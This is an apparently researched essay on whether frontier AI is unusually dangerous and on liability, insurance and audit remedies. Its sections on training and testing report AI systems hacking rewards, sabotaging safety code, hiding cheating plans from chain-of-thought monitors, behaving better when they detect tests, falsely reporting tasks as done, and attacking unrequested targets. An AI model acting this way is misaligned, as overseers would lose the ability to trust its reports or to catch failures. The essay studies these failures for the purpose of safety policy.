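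We would expect the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days if a company loses less by waiting when its rivals wait too. Anthropic's prospectus also fits this explanation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded in October that the company would not slow down alone and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its own research. The November delay went somewhat further than he had predicted. OpenAI has the same difficulty. It says it doesn't know whether its competitors follow comparable standards, and a company has less reason to wait if it can't check whether its rivals are waiting.

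Calls for a slowdown are weak evidence that AI companies differ from ordinary firms, because an ordinary firm caught in a race would make them too, sincerely or not. Established companies can also gain from rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford, as Tech Trenches points out.

A company's private requests to legislators are more revealing. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, its main provision would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state safety rules, though an Anthropic policy lead said two days after Politico's report that the company would revise that part. In his November essay, Amodei asked for much more, including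 mandatory testing and freedom for states to go further, but he named no bill that would achieve this. Anthropic has promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It plans to start the delayed training that same month.

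## Why the systems may be dangerous even in careful hands

Anthropic plans to use its six-week delay to make its models harder to steal and better aligned. How much danger a company can remove in any given time depends on the technology as well as the company. People who hold the special-danger view say that advanced AI has properties that would make it seriously risky even if its makers had all the time they wanted. Drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants share some of these properties, and existing law already deals with the shared ones.

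### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Boeing's MCAS software pushed the nose of the 737 MAX down by following a rule that engineers had written and investigators could read. Engineers don't write rules for most of what a frontier model does. Its behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts bit by bit to make the model's output score better. Researchers can identify some of the concepts that the weights represent, but nobody can read the weights and confirm that the model will never attack a stranger's server.

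Small changes in training can have effects that nobody would think to look for. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, sometimes saying that AI should rule over humans, while the original model gave almost none. In a version of the examples where users asked for insecure code to teach a security class, the effect disappeared, so it depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. No careful developer would deliberately train a product this way, but one who searched the 6,000 examples for hostile opinions would have found none.

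Agents in everyday use produce surprises too. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had their own email accounts, files and command lines. One agent had no way to delete a confidential email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the information was gone. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. The eleven case studies show that such failures happen but don't measure how often, and the agents had no restrictions on their tools. Tighter permissions would have limited the damage, but they would not have made the agents predictable.

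Drugs have the same problem. Chemists choose a molecule but not its side effects, and scientists still disagree about exactly how paracetamol relieves pain. Regulators therefore rely on trials. Aircraft are different, because engineers can calculate much of the risk from the failure rates of parts. American regulators expect each type of failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for a model, so its developer, like a drug company, has to depend on tests.

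### Training can reward the wrong means

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well. If an agent passes a coding test by tampering with the scorer, and nothing catches it, training makes tampering more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend.

In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set. The model had access to the scoring code in the first set, which may explain the difference. METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user would want this sort of conduct, and all ten answers were no. So ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the cheating, just as it didn't explain the agents' conduct in July.

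Cheating can also lead to worse behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025) gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic tasks they knew it could cheat on. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. Standard safety training made it behave well in ordinary conversations but not in all agent tasks.

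The researchers also found an easy remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks of misalignment as an engineering problem, but the remedy is odd enough that an engineer probably wouldn't have guessed it.

The obvious remedy for a model that cheats can backfire. In a 2025 paper on monitoring models' reasoning, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing the plan down. A developer who did this would lose one of the best ways of catching later problems.

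Managers have long known that badly chosen targets can lead people to behave badly. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for because they had sales quotas to meet. AI systems, unlike drugs or reactors, also learn from scores, so a company can now build the same fault into a product and sell it.

### Models that recognise tests

A developer that can't find faults by reading a design must find them by testing, and testing works only if the model behaves the same way in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at telling them apart, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people.

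Training may strengthen a model's ability to recognize when it is being evaluated. In one experimental OpenAI training run, the rate at which the model's written reasoning showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. This is a single run, and the measure misses any awareness that doesn't appear in the text.

There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train several models not to break rules covertly. Across 26 tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested than when they believed the situation was real, so the researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

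Suppose a model does something dangerous in 5% of the situations it treats as real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of tests, its developer will measure a rate of 2%. If the next model recognises 96%, the developer will measure 0.2% and report a tenfold improvement, although the two models are equally dangerous in use.

A model may also behave worse in a test than it would with a customer if it believes that nothing is at stake. In the hacking tests of 2026, some Claude models attacked real companies while claiming that everything around them was simulated. So a developer can't simply add a safety margin to its test results, because it doesn't know whether they make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

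An AI model can learn to detect when it is being tested and behave better during the test, even if nobody at the company wants it to. A drug can't detect that it is in a clinical trial. Cars can be programmed to detect tests, and Volkswagen programmed its diesels to run cleaner during emissions tests. Regulators exposed that fraud in 2015, after researchers had measured the exhaust on the open road. AI developers also monitor their models in real use, but cheating that a model has learned may be harder to find than Volkswagen's, which engineers had deliberately written into the software.

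### Do safeguards keep up?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models' average success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from about 10% in early 2024 to 50%. In every system it tested, AISI also found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. But the safeguards were improving too. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

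Those safeguards stop users from misusing a model but do much less about what an agent does on its own initiative. In September 2026, AISI published tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI ran with its hacking classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Everything took place in a simulation, and customers get a version with the classifiers on.

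These figures don't prove that Astra is more willing to attack, because a better hacker completes more of the attacks it starts, but the distinction matters little to a potential victim. Newer models are not always worse. Anthropic's did severe harm in simulations less often than Mythos 5 had. Neither company has brought the rate close to zero, though, and the number of agents is growing quickly.

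OpenAI warned in September that development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer", according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

This difficulty is smaller for aircraft and reactors, because a new design takes years to certify and then changes slowly. Nineteenth-century American steamboats are a closer match. Builders raised boiler pressures faster than anyone learned to make boilers safe, and explosions killed thousands of people before Congress passed a law in 1852 that set up a serious inspection system. It took decades and this law for safeguards to catch up.

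### One flaw in every copy

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so any flaw in one copy is in all of them. This is true of any mass-produced design. Every 737 MAX had the flight-control software MCAS, so regulators had to ground the whole fleet. AI companies can fix a flaw faster than carmakers can, because they can replace a model on their own servers overnight, while a carmaker has to recall its cars one by one. They lose that advantage if they publish the weights, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

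The greater difficulty is that developers use models to check other models. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous action in 100. If a second monitor's mistakes are independent of the first's, the two together miss only one in 10,000. But a copy of the first monitor will tend to miss the same actions, so the pair may still miss almost one in 100. The Anthropic monitor failed in a similar way when it accepted Mythos 5's statements about a simulation as true.

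Aircraft designers call this common-cause failure, and Airbus guards against it by using flight computers with different hardware and with software from different teams. AI developers could similarly use a rival's model as the monitor. That would help, but perhaps less than hoped, because the companies train their models on similar data. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

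Unlike a faulty aircraft, an agent can also pass unsafe practices on to others. Shapira and colleagues saw this happen, as it did on the message board in July.

### Normal accidents

Engineers and sociologists have known for decades that serious risk can remain despite reasonable care. The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic account in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he began after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The plant's main cooling pumps stopped. The backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then opened and stuck open. A light in the control room went off when the signal to close the valve was sent, and the operators thought the valve had closed. They also thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

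None of these failures was remarkable. Perrow argued that accidents of this kind are bound to happen in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways operators don't expect and can't quickly see. Tight coupling means that each step sets off the next with little time to intervene. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are inherent in the system, not that they are frequent. Adding safety devices doesn't always help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

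By Perrow's standard, the July break-in was an avoidable accident. It was complex, involving impossible tasks, a package server, an improvised message board and another company's exposed passwords. But it was not tightly coupled, because the test went on for days and OpenAI could have stopped it at any moment without hurting anyone.

That may change as agents get faster. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for security professionals, says the operator in July was new in its speed and autonomy, not its techniques. It recommends familiar defenses, such as isolating whatever runs code and monitoring credentials. But greater speed tightens coupling. If the next swarm needs minutes where this one needed hours, staff who answer an alert after half an hour will be too late.

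Perrow's critics include researchers at Berkeley who, from the 1980s, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They attributed this to constant training, spare capacity and a habit of letting junior staff stop an operation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the safety record of American nuclear weapons and found so many near misses that he sided mostly with Perrow. The Berkeley findings are still a reasonable guide to which practices an AI company should copy.

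Perrow judged risky technologies by how bad the worst accident could be and whether there were alternatives. He would have abandoned nuclear power, restricted some genetic research and kept air travel. Genetic research is perhaps the most useful precedent for AI, because its dangers begin in the laboratory, before there is any product. Rogoff, in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, compares the break-in with the unproven theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and worries about minor human errors that AI amplifies. A better-established case is the 1978 smallpox outbreak in Birmingham, England, which almost certainly came from a university laboratory and killed a photographer who worked upstairs.

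Each of the five properties has some precedent, but AI is unusual in combining all of them with the ability to look for a way around its own safeguards. The two best-known camps of writers on the subject disagree about whether this makes AI a different kind of danger.

### The case for "AI as normal technology"

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean trivial. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) sums up the idea by listing what is normal for a powerful technology, including a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up.

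Their argument starts from the difference between what a model can do and what people let it do. A model can act only through the systems people connect it to, and institutions are slow to connect it where mistakes could do serious harm, partly because earlier tools have failed. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Each step between a laboratory and a hospital ward gives companies, regulators and users a chance to notice a problem.

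Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see control as mostly a matter of engineering and institutions. Companies can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, and give it only the access it needs. They will usually want to, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did well while Cruise and Uber, which had worse safety records, dropped out. They accept that markets often fail. Meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies all competed by neglecting safety, but this stopped once regulation made them bear the cost.

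"AI as Normal Technology" does not expect training a model to behave well to be the main defence against misuse, because whether an action is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A persuasive email may be marketing or part of a fraud, and the model writing it can't tell which. Spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whoever wrote the email. The same defences would help against a misaligned system.

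"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero and that research could tell us. In a famous thought experiment, an AI takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it uses up the world's resources. The paper answers that a robot that stole paperclips from a shop to save time would be switched off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A system that pretends to be safe is harder to catch, but the paper calls deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". It argues that defenders can examine a model's internals and that advances in AI also improve detectors.

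They therefore favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks it can't predict. This includes incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and stronger defences in fields such as computer security. Most of these measures would be useful even if the authors were wrong about AI. They oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because it would be hard to enforce and would make everyone depend on the same few models. They cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when most computers ran the same software. The special-danger view shares this worry but draws the opposite conclusion.

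The authors see a modest role for liability. They think it suits AI better than trying to work out every risk beforehand, but they mention that causation can be uncertain and that liability could discourage useful technology. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan answered the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

### Alexander's reply

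The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to become vastly more capable within about ten years by speeding up its own development. In their reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), its members, including the blogger Scott Alexander, agree that control is valuable, especially early on, because it gains time, but they doubt it can last. In ordinary computer security, people assume that they know who their friends are and that their enemies have limited resources. A spy agency can't assume either, so even with excellent computer security, it must worry that its own staff may work for the enemy. The group thinks very capable AI will put everyone in the spy agency's position, and that alignment will then be indispensable.

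The analogy is good but limited, because it depends on systems much more capable than today's. The July agents only partly fit it. They got past security at two companies, but they left tens of thousands of messages describing what they were doing.

The reply from Alexander's group is strongest on the behaviour of companies. Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at hospitals and courts, which are cautious, but the most reckless users may set the pace of adoption. The group cited the recent case of Grok, which went offline briefly after praising Hitler, and millions of people kept asking it questions when it came back. If a robot misbehaves in a shop, an owner in a hurry may soon switch it back on. The group also expected AI companies to be among the first to give their models real power, because nobody regulates their internal use very closely.

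The group also criticizes the idea of a speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had offered nuclear war as a risk that is not speculative. But on the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, so estimating that risk also relies heavily on judgment. In early March 2020, people could still call a Covid pandemic speculative. This objection is mostly right. Uncertainty about whether a risk is zero is a reason to do research, and it can also be a reason to take precautions in the meantime.

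Other critics object to the word "normal". Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) calls AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers on nuclear and environmental risk who claim no special knowledge of AI, makes the opposite complaint. It argues that new risks usually look much more like old ones than people admit, and that the useful remedies are less sweeping than either side supposes.

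Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of this in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that "normal" doesn't mean predictable, and that chatbots' effects on mental health had surprised most observers. They said Alexander's reply about the speed of adoption didn't address their argument, and that common claims of rapid adoption confuse having access to AI with relying on it. For instance, surveys found that most doctors used AI, but only about 12% had used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, one percentage point more than the year before. They also denied that self-improving AI would become all-powerful, because the main obstacles to building and using it lie outside the model. But they admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself, and that they would then probably be wrong about everything at once.

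They were more confident about safety than before. They wrote that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough.

### What the authors said after July 2026

By September 2026, a year later, they were less sure. Their essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* agrees with the security specialists that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately and that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they now write that controlling agents is "not a solved problem" and can't be done just by applying 30-year-old security methods. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with the models, provided companies and governments invest enough in it.

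They say they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, before anyone deploys them. They also say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They underestimated how unevenly AI improves, which left them unprepared for how fast it got better at hacking.

The first two mistakes are central to their argument that society has years to notice a problem because AI gains power only through deployment. A company that gives agents a command line and a route to the internet has in effect deployed them, whatever it calls the exercise, and no hospital board or regulator slowed OpenAI down. The original essay also predicted that agents trained to pursue a single goal over long periods would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. OpenAI's agents were effective, though they had been trained on many tasks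 and so aren't an exact test of that prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor keep much of the framework. They still think a company does more good by spending an extra dollar on control than on alignment, because companies have neglected control and they alone decide whether to use it. They want AI control to become a profession, like computer security, and the law to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself and would rather strengthen defences against specific threats, starting with hacking because agents can do it without human help.

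They also claim support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still fairly harmless. The agents of 2026 were caught when, in the authors' view, they were far from able to do serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside reviewers of the July attack, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same facts. She wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. She fears it was the last clear warning because later swarms could cover their tracks better and companies could hide the problem. Her percentage is a feeling rather than a measurement, but she identifies a real weakness in the continuity hypothesis, because people can count only the incidents they discover.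 Even the July agents went unnoticed for days, although they made little effort to hide from human investigators.

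## Strict liability, insurance and rules that apply before harm

A developer that took every reasonable precaution and still harmed a stranger would not be liable for negligence, but it could be liable under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. That rule covers the few activities, such as blasting, that remain dangerous even when done carefully. If frontier AI is uniquely dangerous, developing it could qualify.

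### From a flooded mine to a two-part test

The doctrine comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). In 1860 John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir above some abandoned coal workings. They found old shafts and did not seal them properly, and when the reservoir filled, the water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, and he was not legally responsible for the carelessness of independent contractors, but the House of Lords still held him liable. It adopted a lower judge's rule that someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril", and limited the rule to unusual uses of land. An AI laboratory whose models escape because a contractor left a network open is in much the same position as Rylands.

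American courts developed the rule into the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities. The current summary is section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, published by the American Law Institute. It sets two conditions:

- the activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and
- the activity is not one of common usage.

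If both hold, the defendant is strictly liable for the physical harm that results. A Restatement is not a statute, and many state courts still use the 1977 version, whose six factors include the activity's value to the community. Calo's prediction that courts will spare a socially useful technology is therefore most likely to come true in those states.

The first condition can be hard to meet. In 1979 a tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a railway yard near Chicago. Families had to leave their homes, and the clean-up cost nearly $1 million. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it. He reasoned that tank cars leak because somebody has maintained or inspected them badly, and that negligence law can deal with that.

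Posner's reasoning is the ordinary-firm view applied to chemicals, and an AI company would certainly cite it. But to escape strict liability, the company must argue that reasonable care would have prevented the accident, which is what the plaintiff needs to prove in negligence. American plaintiffs may plead both claims together, so whichever position the company takes on reasonable care will help the plaintiff with one of them.

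### Training, testing and selling

Training a frontier model is uncommon, because only a handful of companies do it. Its risk is harder to establish. A model that only produces text during training can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it or steals it, and a court might well blame the use or theft instead of the training. But training that involves tools carries much the same risk as testing. OpenAI's agents were still in training when they found a way onto the internet in May.

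Hacking tests are the strongest candidate for strict liability. Few organisations run them on frontier models with the safeguards off, and models from several developers have attacked outsiders during them. The likely defence is Posner's argument that negligence law is enough when reasonable care would prevent the harm, since a closed network would probably have prevented the intrusions in the OpenAI and Irregular tests. That defence is weaker for tests like AISI's, which need the open internet to be realistic. It would fail if agents kept getting out of networks that independent experts had judged secure.

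Selling access to a model is the weakest candidate for strict liability, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. The official comments on section 20 explain that an activity can be in common usage even if only one company carries it on, as with an electricity company whose wires run through the whole community. Section 24 also excludes people hurt while seeking a benefit from the activity. A chatbot's user would probably fall under that exclusion, but a stranger the user attacked would not.

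The requirement of physical harm is an obstacle in all three cases. The July agents copied code and took control of servers, but no one has reported that they injured anyone or damaged any equipment. A court would have to find that such agents pose a highly significant risk of doing so, for example by getting into a hospital's systems. Even then, it would award damages only for the injuries and the broken equipment, so Hugging Face could not recover the cost of its investigation this way.

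### Porcaro's case

Porcaro bases his argument on the companies' own statements that their models are rapidly getting better at breaking into systems and that guardrails will always be imperfect. He describes this as a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove, which is close to the first condition of section 20. Klonick treats these statements as advertising, while Porcaro would treat them as admissions. A company that has told investors and Congress how hard its models are to control will find it difficult to tell a jury the opposite.

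His rule might make the company hosting a model and the person using it jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect full damages from either. Judges and juries would no longer have to work out from current research what counts as reasonable care. He admits that the case "isn't a slam-dunk", because the doctrine has traditionally covered injury and property damage rather than stolen data and financial loss. He still expects someone to try it in court, and notes that state legislatures could enact it.

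Porcaro's example weakens his argument. He calls the July break-in a perfect case for the doctrine because OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards and did not notice what it had done for nearly a week. Those facts are evidence of carelessness, but they don't show how much risk would have remained if the company had been careful, which is what a court must consider under section 20. Making users liable is also questionable, since a small business that rents an agent has very little control over how its maker trained it.

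The better argument for strict liability is about how often people do dangerous things, rather than how carefully they do them. Suppose a hacking test is worth $2 million to a developer but causes outsiders an average of $3 million in harm, even with every reasonable precaution. A developer that takes those precautions owes nothing under negligence law, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay the $3 million and would cancel the test.

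Cancelling is right only if nobody else gains from the test. If the test would also give the public $4 million worth of warning about what the model can do, strict liability has stopped a test that would have left society $3 million better off. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence largely because of such outside benefits. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) likewise describes calls for across-the-board strict liability as a "siren song". Both objections are weak against a narrower rule for hacking tests, although those tests may also have the greatest outside benefits.

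Another advantage of strict liability in a young field is that it removes the incentive to avoid looking for risks, because the developer pays whether or not it knew about them. A commenter made this point on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*. The post itself goes much further and would make companies criminally liable for their models' acts, as if the companies had committed them. Another commenter replied that if his dog bites someone, he should pay the medical bills but not be treated as though he had bitten the person himself.

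### Losses a firm cannot pay

Liability of every kind deters less when the loss exceeds the defendant's assets. Suppose a developer's activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected cost to society is $100 million a year. If the developer has $50 billion in assets, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected cost is only $5 million a year.

| | Society | Developer with $50 billion |
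|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $1 trillion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss per year at 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $5 million |
| Yearly value of halving the chance | $50 million | $2.5 million |

A precaution that halves the chance of the accident is worth up to $50 million a year to society, but a developer that considers only its own losses will spend at most $2.5 million on it. Any loss beyond $50 billion also makes no difference to that developer. An essay in Noema makes this point about uninsurable risks generally and concludes that ordinary liability cannot control them.

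Strict liability can do worse than negligence here. If the precaution costs $4 million but saves the developer only $2.5 million under strict liability, the developer will skip it. If a court would treat skipping it as negligent, the developer will pay for it, because a careful developer owes nothing and so saves the full $5 million in liability. This works only if the court can identify the right precaution, and neither kind of rule will get the developer to spend more than $5 million a year.

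Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a developer can run out of money without causing a trillion-dollar disaster. A larger company could deliberately limit the money available to pay for harm by moving its riskiest tests into a subsidiary with few assets, unless courts or legislators made the parent company liable.

Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. It draws on both sides of the dispute, arguing that the risk is abnormally dangerous and that the companies cannot be trusted to take reasonable care. But it also warns that a single failure could cause more harm than any victim or insurer "can absorb". A loss that large would also exceed most developers' assets, so the law would deter the largest catastrophes less effectively than smaller ones.

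### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe happens. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), he discusses a plan to let people sue over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. If an AI system causes harm that its developer can afford to pay for, and the same conduct could easily have caused something far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

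In the example above, the developer bears only $5 million of the $100 million expected annual loss. Suppose the conduct that risks the catastrophe also produces a recognisable near miss in one year out of 100. A court could make the developer bear the other $95 million a year, on average, by charging $9.5 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, which a company with $50 billion can pay. A precaution that halved the chance of both the near miss and the catastrophe would then save the developer $47.5 million a year in expected punitive damages and $2.5 million in ordinary damages, which together equal the $50 million a year that the precaution is worth to society.

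The arithmetic depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, the right charge is about $950 million, and a jury would have no good way of choosing between the two figures. Weil's remedy also assumes that whatever prevents near misses prevents catastrophes. A developer could instead cut its bill by hiding near misses, so the remedy needs compulsory reporting to work well.

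Existing doctrine is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless defendants. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a break-in costs its victim $5 million, that suggests a ceiling below $50 million, a tiny fraction of $9.5 billion. Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But that award was still far smaller than the billions of dollars at issue here, which would be for a disaster that didn't happen.

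In 2023 the economist Robin Hanson suggested a more mechanical version, which would multiply the damages for each warning sign that contributed to the harm, such as deception, theft or poor monitoring by the owner. A jury can count such signs much better than it can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, although the multiplier would be somewhat arbitrary.

### Would insurers make developers safer?

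Another remedy is to require developers to carry insurance, which provides more money to compensate victims and gives insurers a financial reason to monitor developers. Suppose the $50 billion developer must buy $200 billion of catastrophe cover. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $20 million a year. If the developer halves the risk and the insurer halves the premium, the developer saves $10 million a year in premiums and $2.5 million in expected losses above the policy's limit. The total of $12.5 million is five times its incentive without insurance, but only a quarter of what the precaution is worth to society.

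If a developer halves its risk, its premium falls only if the insurer notices. Otherwise, the developer has even less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because the insurer pays for accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares it with insurers' efforts to reduce losses, such as inspecting clients, refusing to cover bad practice and paying for safety research. Insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

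Both outcomes have happened before. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured and developed standards for building them. American nuclear operators own a mutual insurer that requires its members to belong to the industry's own inspection body. Cyber insurance, the closest of the three to AI, has a poorer record. For years, cyber insurers relied heavily on questionnaires and competed on price, and many insisted on basic protections only after large ransomware losses around 2020. Trout cites critics who found that insurers encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information.

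Trout concludes that insurers could do a lot of good in frontier AI but probably won't unless legislators design the market carefully. He recommends making insurance mandatory only for catastrophes, which ordinary policies typically exclude, and ideally having a single specialised insurer owned by the developers it covers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone, since it would be paying itself. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research.

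A mutual insurer could let developers examine each other's practices and give them a reason to do so. Its premiums would be very imprecise, though. Boiler insurers could base theirs on many past explosions, but an AI insurer has no catastrophes to learn from, and the models change every few months.

### The nuclear bargain

The United States faced a similar problem when private companies began building nuclear reactors. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor's operator must buy as much private insurance as the market offers, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. After a serious accident, operators give up most of their defences, so they are effectively strictly liable up to that total. Congress has promised to consider what to do about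 any damage above it.

This arrangement makes victims more likely to be paid quickly, but it does little for deterrence. With a $16 billion cap, the developer in the example would have an expected cost of only $1.6 million a year, compared with $5 million without a cap. Halving the risk would cut that cost by $800,000.

The shared payments are the more useful part to copy. Each operator loses money when another has an accident, and after Three Mile Island the industry set up an institute that inspects every plant. But nuclear operators also need a licence from a federal regulator that can shut them down. An AI developer with a liability cap and no regulator would get the same kind of protection without the oversight.

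*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules after the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. These include calls for rules on harm that occurs during testing, where the EU's new product liability directive gives little help. The withdrawn proposal would mainly have made fault easier to prove.

### Klonick's list

If a firm can't pay for the worst accidents, someone has to make it take precautions beforehand. Klonick wants Congress to adopt compulsory incident reporting, independent audits of containment and testing, liability rules for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal hacking tests. She says none of this requires believing that the models are about to go rogue.

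The length of a reporting deadline can determine whether a report arrives before an attack starts. On 27 June OpenAI's staff saw agents attacking the network around their test, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. A duty to report within 72 hours would have produced a report by 30 June, and a seven-day limit would have produced one by 4 July. A 15-day limit could have let the report arrive on 12 July, during the attack. A report alone wouldn't have stopped the test, but an official who asked why agents had got that far might have. Reporting is useful on either view of AI companies, because a count of near misses is also the best available evidence of whether ordinary containment is working.

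Audits suit the ordinary-firm view best. A competent auditor in June could have found a package server that agents had already abused and monitors that nobody had switched on for hacking tests. A precaution that nobody has invented yet is harder to audit. At a conference on 1 December, the technology lobbyist Matt Schruers said legislators must first define what an AI audit measures, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Credit-rating agencies had that conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

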